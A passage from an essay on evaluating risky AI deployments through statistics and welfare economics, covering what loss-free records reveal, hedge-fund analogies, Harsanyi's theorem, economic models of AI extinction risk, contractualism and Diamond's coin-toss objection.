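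The same separation helps with moral luck, where our judgement of people depends on things outside their control. Mason opens with a driver who considers speeding through a junction at night, when there are rarely other cars. Suppose two drivers take this same risk, but only one meets a car and kills somebody. Similarly, two firms could launch identical AI populations with the hazard in the worked example, and only one might suffer the loss. It is reasonable to hold that things went much better in one case than in the other, but less reasonable to reward one firm and punish the other for the same decision, unless the different results are also evidence about the risks they took.

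### What a clean record proves

How much a good record reveals about risk is a question of statistics. Suppose that a population has run for 20 years without a loss. If its hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *h*)²⁰. By a common convention, we rule out at 95% confidence any hazard that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The limit is the hazard at which

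(1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty clean years therefore rule out only yearly hazards above about 14%. The break-even hazard in the worked example is 0.75%, and a population with that hazard would get through 20 years without a loss about 86% of the time. The number of clean years needed to rule it out is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0075) ≈ 398

That is about 400 years, assuming the hazard stays constant. If it rises, we can learn little about the later years from the early ones.

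Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, makes a similar calculation for investors. The usual estimate of a yearly probability *p* is the share of years in which the event occurred. Over *T* years, its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). To estimate a 5% probability with a standard error of one percentage point, an investor would need 475 years of data. By the same formula, estimating a hazard of 0.75% with a standard error of a quarter of a point would take nearly 1,200 years. If the event never occurred during the period, the estimated hazard is zero, and putting that estimate into the formula misleadingly gives a standard error of zero too.

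A 95% test may seem too demanding, since people can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Another approach is to ask how much a clean record should change an observer's mind. For example, an observer might start out thinking the population is equally likely to have no hazard or the hazard in the worked example.

- If there is no hazard, the chance of 20 clean years is 1.
- If the worked example is correct, the chance is 0.809.
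- After 20 clean years, the probability that the hazard exists is (0.5 × 0.809) / (0.5 × 0.809 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.447.

Twenty years without a catastrophe should lower the observer's probability that the hazard exists only from 50% to about 45%. That probability would not fall below 5% until the 76th such year, when the hazard, if it existed, would have reached 7.6% a year.

Meanwhile, the case for continuing has weakened. In the first year, the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the population is unsafe and, if it is, a 0.1% chance of a loss, so the expected loss is 0.2 units against a gain of 3. By year 21, those chances are 44.7% and 2.1%, which give a combined chance of about 0.94% and an expected loss of about 3.8 units. Although the observer has become slightly more confident that the population is safe, the expected loss from another year now exceeds the gain.

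The result depends on the starting belief. An observer who began 99% sure that there was no hazard would be about 99.2% sure after 20 clean years and would have good reason to continue. The record can't settle the dispute between these two observers because it barely changes either one's belief.

### Good records that hide a risk

Some fund managers have a reason to try to produce a clean record, because they earn fees for good returns, whereas nobody in these calculations is trying to. Lo describes a hypothetical hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund) called Capital Decimation Partners, which starts with $10 million and sells put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These options pay the buyer if the index falls more than about 7% below its current value within three months. Like an insurer, the fund collects a premium each month and pays out only if the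 market drops sharply. Lo applied the strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| | Simulated fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return over eight years | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much returns vary. Investors use it to check whether a fund has earned its profits by taking risks, and the fund's ratio was about twice the index's. In the 1998 crisis, the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, but it gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. The strategy usually makes money but occasionally suffers an extreme loss, and the Sharpe ratio barely reflects that danger because it measures ordinary variation.

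Lo does not object to the bet itself. Reinsurers, who insure insurance companies, sell cover against catastrophes, but they know the likely losses and hold reserves to meet them. An investor who sees only the fund's returns can't tell that it is in a similar business. Even a client with a full list of a fund's holdings could easily miss the danger. Lo describes a second fund that achieves the same kind of exposure by buying more of a share as its price falls and selling as it rises. Inspectors of an AI population might have the same difficulty if they knew what every system was doing but had no model of how the systems would behave under stress.

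Lo's example shows that one strategy can produce a deceptive record over one favourable period. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved a more general result: a manager with no skill can copy any skilled manager's returns for years without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. Suppose a skilled manager beats a safe investment by 10% every year. An unskilled manager with $100 million can sell options that will pay out $110 million if some unlikely event occurs. If the options sell for 1/11 of that payout, they bring in $10 million, so the fund now holds the full $110 million it might owe. The fund keeps this money if the event does not occur, and appears to have beaten the safe investment by 10%, but it loses everything if the event does occur.

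On Foster and Young's assumptions about how markets price options, the chance of the event is no greater than 1/11, so the fund survives each year with a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 90.9%. In general, the chance of matching a series of yearly growth factors *x*₁, …, *x*_T is at least

1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*_T)

For ten years at 10%, the chance of success is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. If 1,000 unskilled managers tried it with independent bets, about 386 would have flawless ten-year records. The others would be ruined, and their losses would on average cancel out the apparent gains.

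Withholding bonuses until the end, making managers invest their own money, or fining them does not solve the problem. Managers would have to deposit money to cover a fine, and skilled managers could earn more by investing that money for themselves, so a fine large enough to drive out unskilled managers drives out skilled ones too. The later journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two groups using past returns alone, and that reforms will fail unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

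The proof does not carry over exactly to AI, because no market lets an operator exchange a small chance of disaster for a precise yearly gain. But the operator who skips the safeguard makes a similar trade. It reports 3 units a year instead of 2, and has about an 81% chance of keeping up that record for 20 years. The operator's intent makes no difference to the outcome. Foster and Young point out that investors suffer the same result whether a manager is a fraud or has mistaken luck for skill.

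### Longer periods and more populations

The most promising repair is to keep judging by actual outcomes but use a much larger record, covering long periods and many comparable populations, including those that failed. About 400 loss-free years would rule out the break-even hazard, and 40 populations could provide them in ten years. If all 40 had the hazard in the worked example and their losses were independent, the chance of at least one loss in the decade would be 89%. Observers of all 40 would probably discover the danger, although most of the populations would have no losses.

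Leaving out the failures would spoil the comparison. Lo notes that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of closed funds. Lo also calculates that if 30 funds all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them can be expected to show a ratio of about 2, slightly higher than the simulated fund's.

The populations must also be of similar age. In the worked example, the hazard averages 0.55% over the first ten years, which is below break-even, but reaches 2% in year 20. Forty young populations could therefore give an accurate and reassuring estimate of the risk to young populations, but observers would be wrong to apply it to an old one.

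Shared causes are a more serious obstacle. Lo models funds whose returns are unrelated except when a common shock hits all of them, which happens in one period in a thousand. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's own returns, the correlation between two funds is under 1% over the whole period but about 91% during a shock. The funds would therefore look independent in past data until almost the moment they fell together. Something like this happened in the summer of 1998, when Russia's default on its debt changed many correlations overnight. If one event would strike all 40 AI populations in the example, the chance of seeing any loss in ten years falls from 89% to about 5%. Ross and colleagues found that even language models from different developers share errors, which makes such an event more plausible.

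Pooling fails altogether if the loss is irreversible, because it relies on people surviving a loss somewhere, learning from it and changing their policy elsewhere. If the loss kills the people who would judge, all their judgements will come before it and be favourable. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could be as hard to correct, because people might no longer have the power to change policy by the time their welfare fell.

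Judging by realised welfare also fails if there is only one population. AI systems that trade and communicate on the same global networks may be so closely connected that they amount to one population. Observers would then have nothing to compare it with and could not wait 400 years. They would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe from other evidence, such as near misses.

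## The case for judging by expected total welfare

The simplest rule for weighing the estimated probability of a catastrophe against the gains is to choose the option with the highest expected total welfare. The main support for this rule is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi later called its philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", but critics have challenged both the assumptions and the claim that the theorem concerns welfare.

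### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which here means options whose possible results have known probabilities. In the version that Mongin and Pivato set out, the core of it needs three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. There is a number for every result, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher probability-weighted average.
2. Society, or whoever judges on its behalf, also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using its own numbers.
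3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves as if they were maximising expected utility, even if they never assign numbers to outcomes. The most disputed axiom is independence, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C.

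From the three premises it follows that society's value for any lottery is a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

We can see why with two people, Ann and Ben. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set Ann's, Ben's and society's utilities to zero at some option O. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and option B gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Let *a* and *b* be society's utilities for A and B.

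Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 0.5 and Ben 0.3. A lottery with a 50% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a 20% chance of O gives them the same expected utilities, so both are indifferent between it and X. Society must then be indifferent too. Since society ranks by expected utility, the lottery has a social utility of 0.5*a* + 0.3*b*, and so does X.

The same method works for larger numbers. If an option gives Ann 3 and Ben 2, a 10% chance of it (and otherwise O) gives them 0.3 and 0.2 in expectation, which is worth 0.3*a* + 0.2*b*, so the option itself must be worth ten times as much, or 3*a* + 2*b*. Similar mixtures work for negative numbers. If society also prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, then *a* and *b* must be positive.

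Equality does not appear in the proof, but the conclusion rules out any extra concern for how utility is distributed. Anyone who wants to include that concern has to reject a premise, and Diamond's fairness objection is to the premise about society's own preferences.

A weighted sum, like the plain sum, gives the same answer whether we combine people first or outcomes first, provided Ann and Ben use the same probabilities. If they used different ones, an outcome's probability would no longer be a common factor, and the two orders could give different answers.

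Harsanyi's premises do not guarantee equal weights, as he acknowledged in 1955. The weights also depend on how we scale each person's utility, because doubling Ann's utility numbers halves her weight. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the scales to make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no premise of the theorem justifies this.

The verdict on an AI population can depend on whether everyone's welfare is weighted equally. In one version of the worked example, ten identifiable people out of 100 bear the whole loss. Over 20 years, the other ninety gain 54 units in total, while the ten can expect to lose about 70. The population would pass if the ten people's welfare counted less than about three quarters as much as everyone else's. The theorem allows unequal weights, so ruling them out requires a separate argument for impartiality.

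### Whether the theorem is about welfare

Amartya Sen raised a more basic doubt in several papers from 1969 onwards. Suppose Ann prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Her utility numbers then have a larger gap between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. She may simply enjoy gambling, so the larger gap doesn't show that the second $500 would do more for her welfare than the first. The numbers represent her choices between lotteries, and if we cube the expected utility of every lottery, the lotteries stay in the same order but the gaps change.

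So the sum in Harsanyi's theorem may not be a sum of welfare. For example, suppose Ann and Ben are cautious, and the utility that explains each person's choices is the square root of that person's welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has the higher total welfare, 100 compared with 72. But the utilities add up to 10 for the first policy and 12 for the second, so a society that satisfied Harsanyi's premises and weighted their utilities equally would choose the second.

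The doubt became widely accepted among welfare economists, especially after John Weymark's 1991 survey of the debate. Mongin and Pivato think that many critics overstate it. Sen's argument shows only that the premises do not guarantee that these utilities measure welfare. Showing that they fail to measure it would require separate evidence about people. Theorists, including Weymark, have since proposed additional assumptions under which the utilities do measure welfare.

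Part of the theorem also holds without such assumptions. Society's ranking can still take the form of a sum, but of transformed utilities, so the trade-off between Ann and Ben does not depend on how well off anyone else is.

Anyone who judges an AI population by expected total welfare must therefore also assume that people taking risks give each unit of welfare the same weight, whether they stand to gain or lose it. If the 100 people in the worked example share the loss equally, each stands to lose 4 units. If they are cautious and weigh this loss as heavily as a gain of 8 units, the total loss counts as 800 units instead of 400. The break-even hazard then falls from 0.75% to 0.375%, and the population is worth running for three years instead of seven.

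### Approval that ends before anything goes wrong

Without that extra caution, the population in the worked example keeps its approval through year 7 and loses it in year 8, although people would see no difference between the two years. About 97% of such populations would have had no loss by then, so nearly every operator who followed the rule would shut down a population that had never had one.

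Suppose the loss happens in year 3. The expected loss that year was only 1.2 units, so people were right to let the population run, given what they knew. Similarly, if year 8 passed without the loss, that would not show that they were right to continue.

A loss can show that the estimate of the hazard was too low. For example, suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the hazard in year *t* is *t*/1000 and a 10% chance that it is five times as high. Their overall estimate for year 3 is about 0.4%, low enough to continue. If the loss then happens in year 3, the chance that the higher hazard is correct rises from 10% to about 35%. For a second population of the same kind about to enter its fourth year, the estimated hazard rises from under 0.6% to nearly 1%. People should now stop the second population, even though it has not changed.

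Downward revisions matter just as much. If new evidence halved every hazard estimate in the example, the population would be worth running for 14 years. So approval under this view is always provisional and only as reliable as the latest estimates.

The rule counts only future welfare, which can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. The example allows only one loss, so once it has happened the population carries no further danger and is again worth 3 units a year. Restarting the population the next day would then increase expected total welfare. With a real population, people could rarely be sure that the danger had passed, and the loss itself would be a reason to doubt it.

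The same calculation applies to precautions. The safeguard introduced earlier lowers welfare by 1 unit a year and removes that year's hazard, so it is worth using when 400 times the hazard is more than 1, which is the case from year 3. An operator who ran the population unprotected for two years and used the safeguard from then on would never need to shut it down.

### Trading growth against extinction

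Economists have applied this kind of reasoning to AI on a much larger scale. Pinter, for example, uses a model of diverted computing capacity to compare expansions by their expected welfare. The usual starting point is the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when the growth that AI could bring would justify a risk of human extinction. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), contains two models.

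In the simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a constant chance *δ* of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI is worth having as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ 10%

Jones puts *v* at about 6 for an average American today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is roughly $40,000. If *δ* is 2%, the left side is 12%, so people should stop at once. If *δ* is 1%, the left side is 6%, and they should continue until *v* reaches 10. The case for stopping grows because people become richer and so have more to lose by dying, even though the hazard does not rise in this model.

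How long it takes *v* to reach 10 depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Jones measures this by relative risk aversion, which we can call curvature. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if curvature is 1, three quarters if it is 2, and seven eighths if it is 3. With a curvature of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

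In the other model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when people adopt AI. Jones compares a world with AI to one where consumption grows by 2% a year, and works out the largest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

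Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, because utility then has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives, by contrast, do not lose value as people get richer. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones notes that this gain is in the same units as the risk of extinction.

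Jones admits that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", and cautioned in Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. The results do show that two people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions about AI because they disagree about the value of being richer. A poor person should also accept more risk than a rich one, since extra consumption is worth more to the poor person.

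Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend this work to dangers that appear after AI has taken over the main decisions in society. The phrase "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. They break it into four probabilities: that AI able to replace all human labour arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and, if they do not, that it cannot correct its goals when circumstances change (*p*₄). Then

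p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner who maximises expected welfare would accept, and do not try to estimate the true p(doom). Their main case assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and curvature is 1.5. The planner then accepts a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. With a curvature of 1, the limit is about 45%.

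They also consider a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption. When consumption grows at a steady rate, this hazard rises by the same amount every year, as in the worked example. With a curvature of 1.5, they find that the planner should never accept it. With a curvature of almost exactly 1, their results imply that the planner would accept at most a hazard that starts at about 0.9% a year and rises by about 0.03 percentage points annually. Even this hazard makes extinction certain eventually, and the planner accepts it only because discounting gives the distant future little weight.

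The limit of 0.28% looks like a strong argument for caution, but most of its strength comes from the value that the model places on life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a consumption level of 1, which they interpret as subsistence. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 on this scale, although people in rich countries do not consume anything like 47,000 times what they need to survive. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth

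2 × (√47,000 − 1) ≈ 432

years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's models. If we use 6 instead and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner vary growth, discounting and curvature widely, but none of those variations tests this assumption. Jones's figure has a firmer basis because it comes from the values that American policymakers use.

Placing a high value on life can justify spending on safety even when the risk is modest. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses US agencies' value of $10 million for an average life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. The main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over about a decade, of which spending can remove at most half. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8%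 of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if we give no weight to future generations. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. These results depend on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. Jones notes that it can be best to spend nothing when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### Who bears the loss, and whether losses come together

The main complaint against expected total welfare is that it ignores who bears a loss and whether people suffer their losses together. Jones acknowledges in the 2023 paper that the planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each individual has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones notes that taking this view into account could lower the acceptable risks.

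Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this feeling. A population can replace members who die separately, but it cannot recover if all of them die together, so evolution may have favoured greater aversion to shared risks.

Utilitarians can reply that extinction is worse by their own standard because it also prevents all future lives. Jones's results support this only in part. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

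Another reply is that the complaint often comes from measuring losses badly. If everyone loses at once, nobody is left to help, and institutions may collapse. These effects reduce welfare, so the estimate of the loss should include them. Similarly, if losing 40 units were more than ten times as bad as losing 4, we should have given the larger loss a higher number. On this reply, once the numbers are right, an extra penalty for shared or concentrated losses would count the same harm twice.

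The premise about unanimous indifference gives the strongest support for ignoring correlation. Take the earlier case of 100 people who each have a 1% chance of losing 4 units. None of them has a personal reason to care whether the losses are independent. If society preferred independent losses, it would be willing to give up some welfare to get them, for example by taking 0.01 units from each person. Everyone's expected loss would then rise from 0.04 to 0.05 units, and all 100 people would be worse off by their own judgment.

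This argument does not apply when the victims are known in advance, because people are no longer unanimous. Suppose the loss in the worked example is 100 units instead of 400, and ten identifiable people bear all of it. Over 20 years, the other ninety gain 0.6 units each, and the ten lose about 1.3 each in expectation. The expected total is about +41, so the population passes. The ninety could fully compensate the ten for their expected loss with about a quarter of their gains, but the expected total is the same whether or not they do.

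## The case for judging by each person's chances, and Diamond's objection

Anyone who thinks it matters whether the ninety winners compensate the ten losers has to look at each person's prospect, not only at the expected total.

### When everyone's prospects improve

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, the simplest principle about prospects, one option is better than another if it gives every person a better prospect. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, give an example with two people, Janet and John. One policy raises the welfare of one of them by 900 units, with an even chance for each. Another raises the welfare of both by 400 units for certain. Each has an expected gain of 450 units from the gamble, so both will choose it if they care only about their own expected welfare. A planner who imposed the sure policy to avoid inequality would overrule both people it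 affects, and could not say which of them needed protecting.

The law professors Adler and Sanchirico still think that the planner may do so. Janet and John agree because each considers only their own welfare and not the gap between them. A planner who cares about that gap has a reason that neither of them considered. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, describe a related argument, that the planner knows something the individuals do not. Somebody is bound to lose the gamble, and that person does not yet know that taking it is against their interests.

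This argument is weaker than it looks because somebody is also bound to win. Replacing the gamble with the sure policy would give the loser 400 units and take 500 from the winner. Siding with the loser requires a separate reason to give priority to the worse off, and without one there are no grounds for overruling Janet and John.

In practice the principle settles few cases, because it doesn't apply if even one person's prospects get worse. Judging an AI population that endangers identifiable people requires a way to weigh their risks against other people's gains without simply adding them up. Contractualists compare the strength of individual complaints, while ex ante egalitarians put everyone's expected welfare into a formula that favours equality.

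### Justifying a risk to each person

Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) sets out a natural reading of this, on which people can reasonably reject a principle if somebody's complaint against it is stronger than anyone's complaint against the alternative. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker, Jones, is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but each has only a trivial complaint, so the rescuers should free Jones.

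When harm is uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether people's complaints should be based on the risks they face or the harms they end up suffering. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version, which looks at risks, as a way to "count the numbers without aggregating". Suppose that one safety measure for 100 people would leave one of them dead and another would leave five dead, with the victims determined at random. Everyone faces a 1% risk under the first measure and a 5% risk under the second, so everyone has a reason to prefer the first. A contractualist can therefore choose to save more lives without adding lives together.

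The obvious objection is that the person who dies has lost everything, and it is little comfort to them that the risk was once only 1%. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a version of this objection about socially useful but risky practices. Most of us think society owes compensation to people injured by such practices. But if the small risk was justifiable to everyone beforehand, and only risks can ground complaints, it is hard to explain why the injured still have a claim.

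Letting people complain about actual harm has the opposite problem. According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), it makes the risks that most public policy creates hard to justify, since almost any large project will injure someone badly. But if contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Steuwer proposes a position between the two, using cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In one case, a government must contain a deadly pathogen. One method will cause Bob Johnson, a known resident of Florida, to lose a leg. The other exposes 40 million Californians to a dust that will kill exactly one of them, who has a rare genetic predisposition that nobody can detect in time. As far as anyone knows, each Californian faces a risk of one in 40 million. But one existing person is certain to die if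 the government releases the dust, and Steuwer argues that this person can object to that certainty even on an ex ante view.

In a variation, a giant roulette wheel in the sky picks the Californian who dies, and the result is pure chance. Nobody is now destined to be the victim, so Steuwer thinks the government may spin the wheel. Otsuka thinks it should still choose the method that makes Bob Johnson lose a leg, for the sake of whoever the wheel would pick.

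In another variation, 40 million guns each have an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing at the Californian below, so there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. Contractualists who want to count the eventual victim's complaint could decline to do so when there might be no victim. Steuwer replies that this would make too much depend on trivial changes. If a coin toss decides which of two people suffers, harm is no longer certain once we allow that the coin might land on its edge and spare both. Steuwer concludes that these contractualists should instead reduce the victim's complaint in proportion to the chance that there will be no victim. A catastrophe from an AI population is never certain, so contractualists of either kind would have to discount the complaints against it.

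### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond used a small example in Diamond (1967), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, to attack Harsanyi's argument for ranking options by a sum of utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use a case in which two patients, A and B, have equal claims to one kidney. The patient who receives it gains 1 unit of welfare and the other gains nothing. The doctor can give it to A outright or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

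| Option | Patient | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give it to A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Toss a coin | B | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Total welfare is 1 whichever option the doctor chooses and however the coin lands, so the expected totals are equal too. Diamond thought the coin toss was strictly better, because it gives B "a fair shake". The ex ante Pareto principle doesn't rank the two options, because A prefers to get the kidney for certain and B prefers the toss.

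Preferring the coin conflicts with Harsanyi's second premise, that society ranks options by expected utility. That premise includes independence, which requires a preference between two options to still hold when each is mixed equally with the same third option. Let *a* be giving the kidney to A, *b* giving it to B, and *c* the coin, which is an even chance of *a* or *b*. Suppose society prefers *c* to both *a* and *b*.

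1. Society prefers *c* to *a*. By independence, it must prefer an even chance of *c* or *b* to an even chance of *a* or *b*. But an even chance of *a* or *b* is *c*, so society must prefer the mixture of *c* and *b* to *c*.
2. Society prefers *c* to *b*. By independence, it must prefer an even chance of *c* or *c* to an even chance of *b* or *c*. But an even chance of *c* or *c* is *c*, so society must prefer *c* to that same mixture.

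These requirements contradict each other because society's utility for the coin must be the average of its utilities for *a* and *b*, and an average can't be higher than both.

In the table, A receives the kidney under either option if the coin lands heads. On the sure-thing principle, a form of independence, society should ignore this half of the table because it is the same for both options. On tails, one option helps A and the other helps B, and an impartial judge will think these equally good. But Diamond's reason for preferring the coin depends on both halves. He values B's getting the kidney on tails because A would have got it on heads.

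Even a slightly weaker requirement than expected utility would rule out this reason. Mongin and Pivato consider a society that keeps only dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every possible outcome. If that society is impartial, it must still be indifferent between the two options. Diamond accepted the sure-thing principle for individuals but not for society, because he thought society also cares about how it makes a choice.

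Ex ante egalitarians can write Diamond's preference as a formula. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the expected welfare levels of *n* people, society's score is

W = f(E₁) + f(E₂) + … + f(Eₙ)

where f rises more and more slowly, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone with poor prospects. If f is the square root, giving the kidney to A scores 1 and tossing the coin scores about 1.41, the same figures as in the earlier income example.

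The fair coin would score highest with any other f of this kind. Because f is always increasing, the rule also respects the ex ante Pareto principle. Janet and John's gamble, for example, scores 2√450, or about 42.4, compared with 40 for the sure policy. A lottery that gives B a 10% chance of the kidney scores about 1.26, much of the way from the score for giving A the kidney outright to the score for the fair coin.

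Other formulas also favour the coin toss. The economist Uzi Segal explains in *Randomization and Fairness* how he and Larry Epstein replaced independence with weaker conditions. One is that if society is indifferent between two options but some people are not, society should prefer a coin toss between them, as a natural compromise. Their conditions allow society's score to include products of people's expected welfare. Under the formula E_A + E_B + E_A × E_B, giving the kidney to A scores 1 and tossing the coin scores 1.25.

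All of this assumes that an even chance of the kidney is worth half as much to each patient as the kidney itself. Bradley and Stefánsson drop that assumption. They find that, if society respects the ex ante Pareto principle and people have the same attitude to risk, tossing a coin is better than choosing one person outright only if society dislikes inequality more than the people themselves dislike risk. Suppose the good is $100, and society scores each person's dollars by their square root. Society then thinks that $100 for Ann and nothing for Bob is as good as $25 each. If Ann and Bob each value an even chance of $100 as much as a certain $40, tossing the coin is better than giving one of them the money outright. If they are so cautious that they value that chance at only $20, the coin is worse, and society should give one of them the money.

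### Replies that keep independence

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society's decisions should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and therefore satisfy expected utility theory. Sen pointed out that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example is a reason to doubt that expected utility is the right standard for society. Segal mentions another reply of Harsanyi's, that a lottery doesn't make the result more equal, because one patient still ends up with everything.

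Harsanyi's more interesting argument, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, appeals to a "great lottery of life". Before A and B had identities, each had the same chance of turning out to be either person, so giving the kidney to A is already the result of a fair lottery, and another toss adds nothing. Grant and co-authors (2010) respond that a lottery over who one is and a lottery over what one gets need not obey the same axioms. A simpler objection is that nobody held the lottery of identities, and a doctor who told B that it had already taken place would not have given B any chance.

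The philosopher John Broome's reply, as Bradley and Stefánsson explain, accepts Diamond's judgement. If tossing a coin is fairer, we should include that fairness when we describe the outcomes. "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "A gets the kidney and B never had a chance". Suppose that being passed over without a chance lowers B's welfare by 0.2 units. Giving the kidney to A outright then produces a total of 0.8 however the coin lands, and the toss produces 1. Adding up welfare now favours the toss, without violating independence.

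The worry is that independence then rules out almost nothing. Segal imagines a game-show contestant who will win a prize if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, a charity will give a million dollars to the schools of one of two counties. A contestant who does not care which county benefits should not care which one the host names. Cases like this make independence attractive. But a contestant who was indifferent between the counties and still cared which one was named could say that a gift to a county when a prize had been possible was a different outcome from the same gift without that possibility. Any set of preferences could be defended this way.

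We could allow a new description only when the difference gives people a good reason to care. Unfairness to B seems to qualify, and the county's name in the game show does not. But then the argument is about which reasons are good, and independence can't help settle that question. Fleurbaey and colleagues find something similar when they let the value of each outcome depend on what might have happened instead. Diamond's critique then seems "powerless" against views that evaluate whole outcomes, but dominance becomes "much less constraining". Their rationality conditions are weak enough to allow the ex ante approach Diamond recommended.

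Adler and Sanchirico, drawing on Broome, also doubt that equal expected welfare is a good measure of fairness. Suppose an official decides to research two people's family histories and give a scarce good to whoever has less Jewish ancestry. If, as far as anyone knows, each is equally likely to get it, their expected welfare is equal, but the procedure is unfair because the criterion is discriminatory. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian account cannot properly explain when fairness requires a random choice. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, goes further and denies that fairness applies directly to prospects, so on his view making them equal has no value in itself.

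These objections count more strongly against the formula than against Diamond's original judgement. Someone can think that B deserves a coin toss without thinking that every method that gives B an expected welfare of ½ is equally fair.

### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin has landed heads. The doctor can now give the kidney to A or toss again. If we look only at what can still happen, these options are the same as in Diamond's table, so the ex ante rule that favoured the first toss also favours tossing again after each toss.

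Adler and Sanchirico modify this example, which Broome devised, so that each further toss uses up 1 of the planner's 100 units. The planner scores each option as the total minus half the gap between the two people's expected welfare. With 100 units left and the coin on heads, stopping scores 100 − 50 = 50. Tossing again leaves 99 units and makes the two people's expected welfare equal, so it scores 99. The planner keeps tossing until only 2 units remain. Under the square-root rule, the planner stops at the same point if they compare stopping with just one more toss.

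The planner's preferences are inconsistent over time. Before the first toss, the planner would promise to accept the result, because tossing again would waste welfare without making anyone's initial chances more equal. Once the coin has landed, the planner would want to break that promise, although nothing unexpected has happened.

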